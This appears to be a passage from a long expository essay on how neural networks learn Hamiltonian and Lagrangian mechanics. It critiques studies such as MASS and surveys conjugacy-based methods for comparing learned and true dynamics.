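Both are constant. The rate of change of E′ is ẍẏ + ẋÿ + ẋy + xẏ, and substituting ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y makes everything cancel. But the two energies rank motions differently:

| Motion | E | E′ |
|---|---|---|
| x = cos t, y = 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x = cos t, y = cos t | 1 | 1 |
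| x = cos t, y = −cos t | 1 | −1 |
| x = cos t, y = sin t | 1 | 0 |

E is the sum of the energies of two oscillations, one along each diagonal of the plane, and E′ is their difference. Motions with the same E can have different values of E′, so no formula converts E into E′. If the test states are spread equally along both diagonals, E and E′ are uncorrelated, and the best straight-line fit of one to the other has an R² of 0.

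A Lagrangian network's loss compares only accelerations, so it is the same for L′ as for L, and the network could learn either. The matrix ∂²L′/∂v² has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so it has an inverse, and the formula returns the correct accelerations (−x, −y). A network that had learned L′ perfectly would predict every trajectory correctly, so its trajectories would also conserve the textbook energy. The network would appear to have failed only if its own energy were compared with the textbook energy, because the two differ.

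Some network designs exclude L′ or E′. Deep Lagrangian Networks, an earlier method that Cranmer and colleagues describe, require kinetic energy to be positive at every nonzero velocity, but the kinetic term ẋẏ in L′ is negative whenever the body moves right and down. A Hamiltonian network that receives ẋ and ẏ as the momenta of x and y can't learn E′, because E′ requires the two momenta to be exchanged. Such restrictions steer training toward the familiar answer, although data on the motion alone don't favor it.

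Even a single spring has alternative Lagrangians. The Lagrangian v⁴/12 + x²v²/2 − x⁴/4 gives a = −x except when the spring is at rest at the centre, and its conserved energy is the square of the usual energy. This alternative is easy to recognise because the two energies increase together.

Offen cites a result that generic systems with two or more coordinates have no alternative Lagrangians, and that the exceptions have extra geometric structure and conserved quantities. But physicists often study such exceptions. For example, Offen's main test system, two oscillators with a weak coupling of 0.1, has the alternative Lagrangian ẋẏ − xy + 0.05(x² + y²), as one can check by differentiating.

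### Ruling out L = 0

Offen's method uses Gaussian process regression rather than a neural network. Here that amounts to choosing, from the functions that meet a list of conditions, the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size and roughness. The main condition is that the Lagrangian L satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation at every observed position, velocity and acceleration.

L = 0 satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation for every path, including paths that no body would follow, because both sides are zero. It is therefore consistent with all data and predicts nothing. Offen calls any function with this defect a null Lagrangian. Cranmer and colleagues' loss penalises L = 0 because they first solve the equation for the acceleration. With their substitute for the matrix inverse, L = 0 predicts zero acceleration everywhere, which doesn't fit the data.

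Offen excludes it by fixing the value of L and the momentum ∂L/∂v at one reference state. He proves that this loses no generality, because a suitable choice of F and c turns any Lagrangian into an equivalent one with the required values. The values can't both be zero, or the smallest function that meets the conditions is L = 0 again. These two conditions still permit some null Lagrangians, such as a constant plus a multiple of the velocity. A further condition removes them by requiring the two sides of the Euler-Lagrange equation to differ by a chosen nonzero amount for some acceleration that the system would not have. Offen leaves this condition out of the fitting for practical reasons and suggests checking afterwards that the difference isn't zero.

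The energy is unique if all three conditions hold and there are no alternative Lagrangians, but otherwise it may not be. Offen's convergence theorem guarantees that, as the observations fill the space of states, the learned function converges to a Lagrangian that gives the right motions, though not necessarily to the one that generated the data. For the coupled oscillators, the preference for a small norm determines whether the learned function approaches the textbook Lagrangian or one of its alternatives.

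### Which imposed feature helps

If Hamiltonian networks predict well because they conserve energy, their success is some evidence that the Hamiltonian form suits learning physics. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation by separating the features the design imposes. They compared Hamiltonian networks with a neural ODE, a network that outputs the state's rate of change without using a Hamiltonian. They trained both on simulated pendulums with several links and on pendulums made of springs, using five random seeds, and measured errors over predictions 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

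The first test was energy conservation. The Hamiltonian networks predicted better than neural ODEs, but when prediction error was equal, they conserved the true energy no better. For both, the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned H exactly, but the loss constrains only the slopes of H, and small errors in slope can add up to a large difference between the learned H and the true one across phase space.

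Next they added a penalty to the neural ODE that pushed it toward symplectic motion. On ordinary phase space, a set of equations comes from a Hamiltonian exactly when a certain matrix of its derivatives is symmetric, so the penalty measured the departure from symmetry. This imposes the Hamiltonian structure without making the network output an H. Even at its best strength, the penalty improved the results negligibly.

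Gruver and colleagues gave the neural ODE second-order structure by fixing dx/dt = v and letting the network learn only the acceleration. This removed most of the gap between the neural ODE and the Hamiltonian network, and for many systems the two then matched. A gap remained for systems described by angles, where H is a much simpler function than the accelerations that follow from it. This remaining gap disappeared in Cartesian coordinates. The rule dx/dt = v is also the part of the Lagrangian form that Curiel emphasised.

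The result doesn't fully explain the 2019 experiments. Greydanus and colleagues' network learned H as a single function, without this second-order structure built in, and still had a far smaller energy error on the spring. This is probably because a single spring's phase space is a plane, where a trajectory that conserves a roughly correct H has to stay on a closed curve and can't spiral. In the larger phase spaces of linked pendulums, such a trajectory has much more room to drift.

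Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every simulated robot with motors and contacts that they tried, while neural ODEs with second-order structure did much better than plain ones. On the energy-conserving pendulums, a model designed without H could predict about as well as one built around H. A researcher can test whether such a model has learned a Hamiltonian law by checking the symmetry condition on its predicted rates of change, even if no energy can be read from its activations.

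## Which formulation a network picks when it may choose

A Hamiltonian network can only produce a Hamiltonian, so its success doesn't show which formulation training would produce if others were possible. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Xinghong Fu, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained a network, MASS, that can learn more than one formulation. It learns a function of position and velocity, and how to turn the slopes of that function into an acceleration. They report that training led to Hamiltonians on the simplest systems and to Lagrangians on harder ones. MASS clearly learned to predict the motions, but the evidence about which formulation it used is much weaker.

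### How MASS works

MASS has a separate small network for each physical system, which takes the position x and velocity v and outputs one number, S(x, v). It takes the first and second derivatives of S and combines them with each other and with x and v to make 172 terms. These include S_x, S_vv⁻¹S_x and S_xx·S_xx·x, where S_x is the first derivative of S with respect to x, and S_xx and S_vv are the second derivatives with respect to x and v. A final layer multiplies each term by a learned weight and adds them up to predict the acceleration. All the systems share this layer, so the same weights have to work for every system.

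Two of the possible recipes are familiar. If S is the total energy T + V of an ordinary spring or pendulum, the single term −S_x gives the right acceleration, as in Hamilton's equation for the momentum. If S is a Lagrangian, the right recipe is the one that Lagrangian networks have built in,

a = S_vv⁻¹S_x − S_vv⁻¹S_xv·v.

Fu and colleagues penalised large weights and large terms, which pushes the final layer towards using only a few of the 172.

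Fu and colleagues first trained a network on a spring, then added another system after every 10,000 steps, keeping the earlier ones in the loss. The added systems were, in order, a pendulum, a body pulled along a line toward a point by gravity, a spring at relativistic speeds, and two invented variations on the relativistic spring. They repeated this with up to 1,000 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, and called a network correct if its mean squared error was below 0.005 on every system it had seen.

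### What Fu and colleagues found

When trained on the spring alone, MASS used many more terms than it needed. The acceleration is −x, and MASS can use x directly in its terms. If a network learns S = x² + v² + xv, for example, the second derivatives of S are constants (S_xx = 2, S_vv = 2 and S_xv = 1). The terms S_xx·x, S_vv⁻¹x and S_xv·x are then all multiples of x, and many different weighted sums of them give −x. Fu and colleagues found that the active terms were strongly correlated with one another, and concluded that they mainly represent a single theory.

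Training on more systems removed some of this redundancy. In one network examined closely, the number of terms making up 99% of the total magnitude on the spring fell from 20 to 6 during training. The harder systems also revealed networks that had fitted only the earlier ones, with one seed failing at the pendulum, another at gravity and another at the relativistic spring. Other networks failed on an easy system but recovered once training included a harder one, so the share of correct networks sometimes rose as systems were added.

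Fu and colleagues fitted each network's S with c₁T + c₂V to decide which formulation it had learned. They called the network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90% of the networks trained on just the spring or the pendulum were Hamiltonian. From the gravity problem onwards, most were Lagrangian.

A further test looked at the calculation as well as S. It asked whether the active terms could be recombined into the two terms of the Lagrangian recipe, under a constraint that every active term be used in full. For comparison, Fu and colleagues did the same with the Hamiltonian's single term, −S_x. The average scores for correct networks were:

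| System | R² for the Lagrangian | R² for the Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

When the researchers used two randomly chosen terms as the target instead, the fit usually failed, so the constraint does keep the 172 adjustable numbers from fitting arbitrary targets. MASS also predicted the double pendulum about as well as a Lagrangian network does, with an energy error of 0.4% per 100 steps, even though the Euler-Lagrange equation was not imposed on it. From these results, they suggest that "the Lagrangian is all you need" and that the 172 terms contain no third description of mechanics.

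### The sign test ignores the recipe

The sign test looks only at S, but the same S can be used in different ways. For the ordinary spring, all four of these combinations predict the correct acceleration, −x:

| S | Recipe | Verdict of the sign test |
|---|---|---|
| ½v² + ½x² | −S_x | Hamiltonian |
| ½v² − ½x² | S_vv⁻¹S_x | Lagrangian |
| ½v² + ½x² | −S_vv⁻¹S_x | Hamiltonian |
| ½x² − ½v² | −S_x | Lagrangian |

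The last two verdicts don't match the recipes. In the third row the network uses the Lagrangian's term with its sign reversed, and in the fourth it uses the Hamiltonian's term. A network that relies on −S_x doesn't use the velocity part of S, so accuracy alone can't determine the sign of c₁. Fu and colleagues plotted the learned functions and found that many had nearly straight contours, as happens when one of the two coefficients is near zero. They comment that many of the theories lie on the border between Hamiltonian and Lagrangian. For those theories, a small change in S would reverse the verdict.

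(The relativistic Lagrangian printed in the paper shows how easily the sign gets lost. It is √(1 − v²) − ½x², whereas the standard one has a minus sign before the root. At low speeds the printed version is roughly 1 − ½v² − ½x², which is minus the total energy plus a constant.)

Over 90% of the networks came out Hamiltonian on the spring, whereas about half would have if the sign were arbitrary. Something in the set-up must favour the Hamiltonian sign, perhaps the starting weights or the penalties, but it need not be a preference for Hamilton's equations.

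### With one coordinate, −S_x can fit anything

The R² test has a different problem, which is that the Hamiltonian's term can perfectly reproduce any motion along a line with acceleration a(x, v). Let S be minus the integral of a over x, with v held fixed. Then −S_x equals a exactly. For the relativistic spring, where a = −x(1 − v²)^(3/2), this gives S = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2), which Fu and colleagues list as the system's potential energy. As expected, the two scores for this system, 0.9999 and 0.9995, are almost the same.

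The trick works even with friction. For a damped spring with a = −x − γv, taking S = ½x² + γxv makes −S_x equal to the acceleration, although the system has no Hamiltonian in these variables. This works because MASS predicts only the acceleration and takes dx/dt = v as given. A Hamiltonian would also have to satisfy dx/dt = S_v, but here S_v is γx. A high score for −S_x on a one-coordinate system is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a Hamiltonian theory.

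With two coordinates, −S_x becomes a real restriction, and the double pendulum violates it. For small swings of two equal masses on equal rods, in suitable units of time, the angles obey

d²θ₁/dt² = −2θ₁ + θ₂ and d²θ₂/dt² = 2θ₁ − 2θ₂.

The two accelerations cannot both be minus the slopes of one function S, because the first equation would require the mixed second derivative of S to be −1 and the second would require it to be −2. The momenta are p₁ = 2ω₁ + ω₂ and p₂ = ω₁ + ω₂, where ω₁ and ω₂ are the angular velocities. The equations for the momenta are dp₁/dt = −2θ₁ and dp₂/dt = −θ₂, and both right-hand sides are minus the slopes of V = θ₁² + ½θ₂². The Hamiltonian form therefore works for the double pendulum, but MASS received velocities rather than momenta.

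The biggest gap in the table, 0.97 against 0.73, is weak evidence about which recipe training tends to produce, because the choice of variables had already ruled out the Hamiltonian recipe. The first invented system is better evidence because it has one coordinate, so an S that worked with −S_x was available. The networks' calculations still matched the Lagrangian recipe more closely (0.98 against 0.82). On the second invented system, the gap is only 0.06 and neither recipe fits very well.

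Fu and colleagues acknowledge that using velocities gives a Lagrangian an advantage. They write that their choice of coordinates prevents the Hamiltonian expression from reaching a low loss, so the switch to Lagrangians is "not extremely surprising". Their claim about the Hamiltonian is too strong for systems with one coordinate. They propose letting MASS learn its own coordinates to see whether the preference for Lagrangians remains, which would be a much fairer comparison.

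A summary on the website of their institute, IAIFI, omits this caveat. It describes MASS as reaching the Lagrangian "with nobody steering it toward either framework" and concludes that the result reinforces the Lagrangian's privileged status in fundamental physics. Even if training clearly favored the Lagrangian, that wouldn't support this conclusion, because a formulation that is easy to learn from velocities needn't be fundamental. *Hamiltonian Privilege*, for example, treats the Hamiltonian form as the privileged one.

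### Who chose the menu

The choice of the 172 terms also steered the network. There are endless ways to turn a function into an acceleration, and Fu and colleagues offered the network products of first and second derivatives, including the inverse S_vv⁻¹ that the Lagrangian recipe requires. A similar dispute followed a well-known 2009 paper by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson. Their program searched for formulas in recordings of moving objects and, they claimed, found Hamiltonians and Lagrangians without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer objected in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012) that the score used to rank the formulas already contained laws of physics, including a consequence of Hamilton's equations.

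The objection is weaker for MASS, because most of the terms it can choose from belong to neither formulation, and the network that Fu and colleagues examined most closely relied heavily on those terms. After that network had trained on four systems, its main surviving terms were all products of second derivatives with x, such as S_vv⁻¹x and S_xx·S_xx·x. They did not include −S_x or either of the two terms in the Lagrangian recipe. Fu and colleagues suspect that the dependence on x was left over from the first system, the spring. When they put harder systems first, terms with S_x and v became more prominent.

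Such terms can express a correct law in a very odd way. For example, with S = −√(1 − v²), the recipe −S_vv⁻¹x gives −x(1 − v²)^(3/2), which is exactly the acceleration of the relativistic spring. This S is the Lagrangian of a free particle and contains no potential energy, so the spring force comes from the factor x in the recipe. A third description of this system is therefore available to the network, though a physicist would have little use for it.

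A high score for the Lagrangian recipe also does not mean that S is the textbook Lagrangian, since other Lagrangians give the same motion. *PHAST* (2026) shows this problem in an experiment on a frictionless double pendulum. The model used a fixed formulation but learned both the mass and potential terms. It predicted the trajectories with low error but failed to recover the true terms.

### Do the networks agree?

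Fu and colleagues tested whether two independently trained networks learn the same theory, and concluded that they do, with caveats. They trained 50 networks on each of several systems. The networks mostly used the same subset of the available terms, but the sizes of those terms differed a lot between networks. To compare the networks, Fu and colleagues reduced each one's 172 activations to their first principal component, the weighted combination that varies most across the data. In most networks, this component accounted for over 90% of the variance. Nearly all the correlations between different networks' components were close to 1, with a few close to −1 where the sign was reversed.

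However, according to an appendix, this combination corresponds mainly to the true acceleration for the four simpler systems. All of these networks were trained to output the acceleration, so any two that succeeded would correlate strongly on it, even if one had learned a Hamiltonian and the other a Lagrangian. The correlations therefore show only that the networks make the same predictions, which is the weakest standard of equivalence that philosophers discuss. The shared subset of terms is better evidence of a common method, but it can't establish one either, because many of those terms are interchangeable on simple systems.

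Research on other kinds of networks faces the same ambiguity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that claims of "universality" may refer to shared features, shared circuits or a shared algorithm, and that researchers rarely say which. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, for example, can develop different circuits under different training settings, and several circuits can coexist in one network. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied a small transformer and the language model Pythia-70m, networks trained from two different seeds learn the same features only in the sense that some rotation of one network's activation space lines them up with the other's.

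*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules and materials, some of which read text strings and others three-dimensional atomic coordinates. As the models' errors in predicting energy fell, their internal representations became more similar to those of the best model. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' claim that success narrows the range of what networks learn. But the comparison measures which molecules or materials a model represents as similar, and two models could match on that while calculating the energy in quite different ways.

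As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of MASS or a version that learns its own coordinates. Researchers who need accurate predictions still tend to choose the formulation themselves. For example, *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) models free fall around a black hole with a Lagrangian network because such paths are naturally written in spacetime coordinates and their velocities.

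## Testing whether two learned dynamics are the same

Fu and colleagues compared their networks through a quantity that tracked the acceleration, which will be the same for any two accurate networks. A stricter test is to check whether some relabelling of states turns one network's rule for how states change over time into the other's. This test can also compare a network with a textbook law, and it works no matter how unfamiliar the network's variables are.

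### Conjugacy and its variants

Let f be the rule that advances one system by a time step, and g the rule for another. A conjugacy is an invertible map h from the states of the first system to the states of the second, with

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

A correct encoding has to meet this condition, usually written h∘f = g∘h. Applying it repeatedly extends it to any number of steps, so h maps whole trajectories to whole trajectories. For the spring, f rotates (x, p) through the angle Δt. If h converts position and momentum into energy E and phase θ, then g leaves E unchanged and adds Δt to θ.

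In continuous time the condition has to hold for the flows at every t. If h is differentiable, we can check it instant by instant. For systems dx/dt = F(x) and dy/dt = G(y), it becomes

h′(x) F(x) = G(h(x)),

where h′ is the matrix of partial derivatives if there are several variables.

A topological conjugacy requires h and its inverse to be continuous, and a smooth conjugacy also requires them to be differentiable. Orbit equivalence requires h to map trajectories onto trajectories in the same direction, but the two systems may move along them at different speeds. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes topological equivalence from conjugacy on this basis, since only conjugacy preserves the time parameter. Springs of stiffness 1 and 4 both follow closed curves, so they are orbit equivalent, but they aren't conjugate because their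 periods are 2π and π.

Topological conjugacy forgets too much for physics. Take a quantity that decays as dx/dt = −x, so that x(t) = x₀e^(−t), and relabel it with h(x) = x|x|. This map squares the size of x and keeps its sign, and it is continuous in both directions. The new variable is

y(t) = x₀|x₀| e^(−2t),

which obeys dy/dt = −2y. The two systems are topologically conjugate although one decays twice as fast.

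Topologically equivalent systems can behave quite differently. In thin oil, a mass on a spring oscillates as it settles, while in thick oil it creeps back without oscillating. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* that whether two linear systems are topologically equivalent depends on how many eigenvalues of their matrices have positive real parts and how many have negative ones. This rule is safe only if no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Both spring systems have two eigenvalues with negative real parts, so they are topologically equivalent.

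Smooth conjugacy preserves the rates of growth, decay and oscillation near an equilibrium. Differentiating h′(x)F(x) = G(h(x)) at an equilibrium, where F is zero, gives h′F′ = G′h′. With one variable, h′ cancels as long as it isn't zero, which leaves F′ = G′. This doesn't apply to the map x|x|, because its slope at zero is zero and its inverse therefore has an infinite slope there. With several variables, F′ and G′ are matrices with the same eigenvalues, which determine the rates. Smooth conjugacy looks like the right standard for a claim that a network has learned a physical law.

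### The relabelling must also fit the measurements

A network's predictions can be wrong even when its dynamics are smoothly conjugate to the correct dynamics. Suppose a network always predicts double the correct position and momentum of the spring. The spring's law is linear, so doubling a trajectory gives another possible trajectory, and h(x, p) = (2x, 2p) is a smooth conjugacy between the correct dynamics and the network's. If a network's predictions instead always lag by 0.3 time units, the flow over −0.3 time units is a smooth conjugacy.

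Chen and colleagues encountered this freedom when they applied known linear transformations to linear systems and then tried to recover them. The recovered transformations aligned the systems well but generally differed from the ones applied. The researchers proved that many transformations align the systems equally well.

The remedy is a second condition. Let m(x) be the quantity that an experimenter measures in state x, and let r(y) be the network's output when its internal state is y. Then we require

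r(h(x)) = m(x)

as well as h∘f = g∘h. The doubled network fails, because its output is 2x where the measurement is x. If the network's outputs over time determine its internal state, at most one h can satisfy both conditions.

In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) trained for both kinds of match. They trained one large network to imitate many smaller ones, using one loss term to match the internal states after a learned translation and another to match the outputs. The method separated image classifiers trained on different amounts of data, but it detected no separation without the output term.

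They also allowed the translation to be many-to-one. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) calls such a map a semiconjugacy if it is continuous and reaches every state of the second system. Networks often need a many-to-one map because several activation patterns may represent the same state. However, a fitted many-to-one map can satisfy h∘f = g∘h trivially by sending every state to the equilibrium. Requiring the map to reach every state rules this out, as does the condition on the measurements.

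### Canonical transformations

Most smooth changes of variables spoil the form of Hamilton's equations. The ones that keep it for every H are the canonical transformations. With one position and one momentum, and new variables X(x, p) and P(x, p), the test is on the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives:

D = (∂X/∂x)(∂P/∂p) − (∂X/∂p)(∂P/∂x) = 1.

The reason is a short calculation. By the chain rule and Hamilton's equations,

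dX/dt = (∂X/∂x)(∂H/∂p) − (∂X/∂p)(∂H/∂x).

We can now write H as a function of X and P and expand its two partial derivatives in the same way. The terms with ∂H/∂X cancel, which leaves dX/dt = D ∂H/∂P. The matching calculation for P gives dP/dt = −D ∂H/∂X. These are Hamilton's equations with the same H if D is 1. With more coordinates, the test becomes MᵀJM = J, where M is the Jacobian and J is the matrix that swaps positions with momenta and reverses the sign of one set.

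If D is some other constant, Hamilton's equations still hold, with the energy multiplied by D. For example, doubling both of the spring's variables makes D = 4 and multiplies its Hamiltonian by 4. If D varies along the motion, no Hamiltonian gives the motion in the new variables. This happens for the spring if X = x + x³ and P = p, where D = 1 + 3x². A network could store the spring this way and predict it perfectly. Its encoding would still fail a check for Hamilton's equations in X and P, so canonical encodings are only some of the correct ones.

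### A spring stored in sheared variables

Suppose a network stores the state of the spring as

a = x + v³ and b = v.

Nothing is lost, because v = b and x = a − b³. The spring obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, so

da/dt = v + 3v²(−x) = b − 3b²(a − b³)

db/dt = −x = −(a − b³).

Multiplied out, the first equation is da/dt = b − 3ab² + 3b⁵. Few physicists would recognise a spring in that.

The energy ½x² + ½v² turns into

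H = ½(a − b³)² + ½b².

The partial derivatives of H are ∂H/∂b = b − 3b²(a − b³) and ∂H/∂a = a − b³. The first equals da/dt and the second equals −db/dt, so Hamilton's equations hold with a as the position and b as the momentum. The Jacobian test gives the same result, because the partial derivatives of a are 1 and 3v² and those of b are 0 and 1, which makes the determinant 1. The map is a shear in phase space, like one of the blocks in a SympNet.

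Now train a linear probe to read x from a and b. Let the mass swing with amplitude A, so that x = A cos t and v = −A sin t, and sample the motion evenly in phase. Since sin³t = ¾ sin t − ¼ sin 3t,

a = A cos t − ¾A³ sin t + ¼A³ sin 3t.

The probe can remove the sin t term by adding the right multiple of b, but it has nothing with which to remove sin 3t. What remains is the wanted signal, with variance A²/2, plus an unrelated wave with variance A⁶/32. The best possible score is the signal's share of the total:

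R² = 1/(1 + A⁴/16).

R² is 0.94 at A = 1, 0.5 at A = 2, and 0.16 at A = 3. A probe for the force does no better, because the force is −x. The network stores the law exactly at every amplitude, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that it had learned the law only for small swings. Adding b³ to the probe's inputs would raise R² to 1 at any amplitude, but the researcher would first have to think of trying b³.

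### What survives a relabelling

One way round the problem is to compare only those properties that no relabelling can change. *Let's do the time-warp-attend* (2023) relies on the fact that smooth warping of phase space preserves equilibria, limit cycles (isolated closed orbits that attract or repel nearby motions) and their stability. Other properties survive only under the stricter kinds of sameness:

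| Property | Smooth orbit equivalence | Topological conjugacy | Smooth conjugacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | kept | kept | kept |
| Periods of closed orbits | can change | kept | kept |
| Growth and decay rates at an equilibrium | only ratios kept | can change | kept |

A smooth conjugacy h also preserves the number of independent conserved quantities. If C is constant along every trajectory of one system, then C(h⁻¹(y)) is constant along every trajectory of the other, and the same holds in the other direction.

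The sheared spring passes all these checks. Its equations look strongly nonlinear, but its period is 2π at every amplitude. Near the origin, the cubic and higher terms become negligible and the eigenvalues are ±i, as for the ordinary spring. It also has one conserved quantity. A pendulum fails the period check because a swing out to 90 degrees takes about 18% longer than a tiny one. A researcher who can start a network from many states can therefore tell a learned spring from a learned pendulum without translating any variables.

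A mismatch in any of these properties rules out smooth conjugacy. Agreement is weaker evidence, because systems that are not smoothly conjugate can still share every property on a short list.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Finding h itself is hard because there are infinitely many candidates. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, avoid a direct search by first approximating both systems with linear ones. Their method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis or DSA, builds on the Koopman operator, the linear operator that advances functions of the state, instead of the state itself, in time. It has four steps:

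1. Record each system's activity and attach to every time point the recordings from a number of earlier steps.
2. Compress these long lists to r numbers, scaled to have equal variance.
3. Fit the matrix that best predicts the next compressed list from the current one.
4. Compare the two systems' matrices, A₁ and A₂, by computing

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

Here C ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two systems count as similar if a rotation or reflection makes their matrices nearly equal.

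The main test used 240 recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step. Each had learned to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The networks had four architectures, but earlier work had found that they all solve the task the same way, with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. A standard comparison of the shapes of their trajectories grouped the networks by architecture. The DSA distances between them were close to zero, and a classifier predicting architecture from those distances did little better than chance.

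Ostrow and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using three kinds of noisy network with different dynamics and choosing the inputs so that the average trajectories looked the same. DSA separated the three kinds, but the comparison of shapes didn't.

Other researchers have since used DSA as a measure. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* defines the variety of solutions among trained networks as their average DSA distance. The original method is slow on large collections, so Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) developed a faster version, fastDSA, in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*. It chooses r automatically by discarding components that look like noise. They tested this on data from the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, spread over 128 channels. Even with moderate noise, fastDSA chose the correct value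 of three. It also offers three faster ways to search for C. It still minimises the same quantity as DSA, so any fault in the orthogonal alignment carries over.

### Why a rotation is the wrong kind of match

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that an orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Two dynamics can be the same without a small distance between their matrices, because a correct relabelling may stretch the variables. For the spring with snapshots every 0.5 time units, the matrix for (x, p) is a pure rotation, but the matrix for (2x, p) isn't. The smallest distance any orthogonal C gives between them is about 0.54, compared with a size of 1.41 for the rotation matrix itself. The equal scaling in step 2 of DSA would correct for the stretch in this case. But a nonlinear relabelling stretches some regions and squeezes others, and scaling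 whole variables doesn't undo that in general.

An orthogonal match between two Koopman matrices doesn't prove that the systems are conjugate, because many orthogonal matrices correspond to no relabelling of the states. A measurement that gives the same number in every state still does so after relabelling, but an orthogonal matrix can swap it with one that varies. Godara and colleagues also give an example that uses exact Koopman operators rather than approximations. One system shifts infinite strings written with two symbols by one place per step, another does the same with three symbols, and both carry a bit that never changes. Their Koopman operators match under the infinite-dimensional version of an orthogonal transformation. But the number of states that return after n steps is 2·2ⁿ in one and 2·3ⁿ in the other, so the systems aren't conjugate. The example is also a reason for caution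 about methods such as *KoopSTD*, which compare only the Koopman operator's spectrum (its set of characteristic rates).

The alternative is conjugacy-based similarity analysis, or CSA. The researcher first chooses a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is an adjustable number or set of numbers. For each θ, a least-squares fit finds the matrix P_θ that best predicts the second system's measurements at h_θ(x) from the first system's measurements at x. If F and G are the two systems' approximate Koopman matrices, the distance is the smallest value over θ of

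‖P_θ F − G P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

This is the equation h∘f = g∘h rewritten for measurements, and every P_θ comes from an actual relabelling.

Godara and colleagues tested CSA and DSA on the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), which settles to a single value at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. They computed the distances between ten maps with k from 2 to 4. They then relabelled one copy of each map with x + θ sin(πx) and computed the distances again. A method unaffected by relabelling should give the same pattern of distances both times. As θ rose from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between the two patterns stayed close to 1 for CSA but fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered the value of θ.

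A second experiment kept the maps fixed and changed only the functions used to describe them, from sines and cosines to polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. A third experiment used delayed recordings, as DSA normally does, and compared a simple contraction toward ½ with relabelled copies of it. CSA's distance never exceeded about 0.08, whereas DSA's rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger.

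These numbers favour CSA partly because the family of candidates contained the true relabelling in every experiment. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this openly, and did it to isolate the mathematical point. Someone studying a trained network can't be sure that their candidates include the true relabelling. For the sheared spring, the family a = x + cv³, b = v contains it at c = 1, but a researcher who had never thought of cubing the velocity would probably not try that family. The tests also used simple one-variable maps, not trained networks.

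The third experiment may put DSA at some disadvantage. Godara and colleagues prove that the correct alignment is orthogonal when the relabelling maps the distribution of states in one system onto that of the other. Scaling the variables equally brings this condition closer to holding, but the procedure in their appendix appears to omit that step. Their general argument holds because compressed descriptions of the two systems can still keep different functions of the state.

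The choice of family of relabellings also determines which kind of sameness CSA tests. The third experiment used contractions by factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Raising each point's signed distance from the centre to the power 3.1, while keeping its sign, turns the second contraction into the first, so the two are topologically conjugate. A family of smooth relabellings excludes this map and so distinguishes the two rates, as a physicist would want.

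### Learning the relabelling directly

Chen and colleagues' method, DFORM, trains a neural network to be h. The network is invertible by construction because it applies a linear map and then a smooth flow. Training compares the arrows of the first system, after h has carried them over, with the arrows of the second. The score is the average cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means perfect alignment. For two Van der Pol oscillators, which settle onto differently shaped closed orbits, a linear h scored 0.904 and a nonlinear one scored 0.971.

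The cosine does not depend on the length of the arrows, so by default DFORM tests for orbit equivalence. It would classify springs of stiffness 1 and 4 as the same system. Chen and colleagues note that the method can take speed into account, and a test of a physical law would need that option.

A network can also learn h and a simple g together. *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* (Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz, 2021) does this for chaotic systems, using the state recorded each time a trajectory crosses a chosen surface. The network learns an invertible change of variables, h, and a short formula, g, often a quadratic, that maps each crossing to the next in the new variables. Periodic orbits of g are easy to find, and h⁻¹ maps them back to the original system.

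A learned conjugacy h is only approximate, and in chaotic systems small errors grow. *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps* (2025) reports that approximate conjugacies can produce unreliable orbits, and proposes building in the known exact conjugacy between the logistic map at k = 4 and the tent map, whose graph is two straight lines. That conjugacy, sin²(πx/2), is only topological because its slope at zero is zero. Near zero, the tent map doubles distances at each step, while the logistic map quadruples them.

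Suppose a network has learned the spring's dynamics almost perfectly but loses 0.1% of the energy in each cycle. The true trajectories are closed and the network's spiral inward, so strictly the two aren't even orbit equivalent. A yes-or-no test would reject nearly every trained network. Wang, Li and Han (2023), in *Similarity Between Two Dynamical Systems*, instead measure the squared gap between a translated trajectory and the second system's own trajectory, averaged over a time T and minimized over the choice of h. If the result is zero, the two systems are conjugate.

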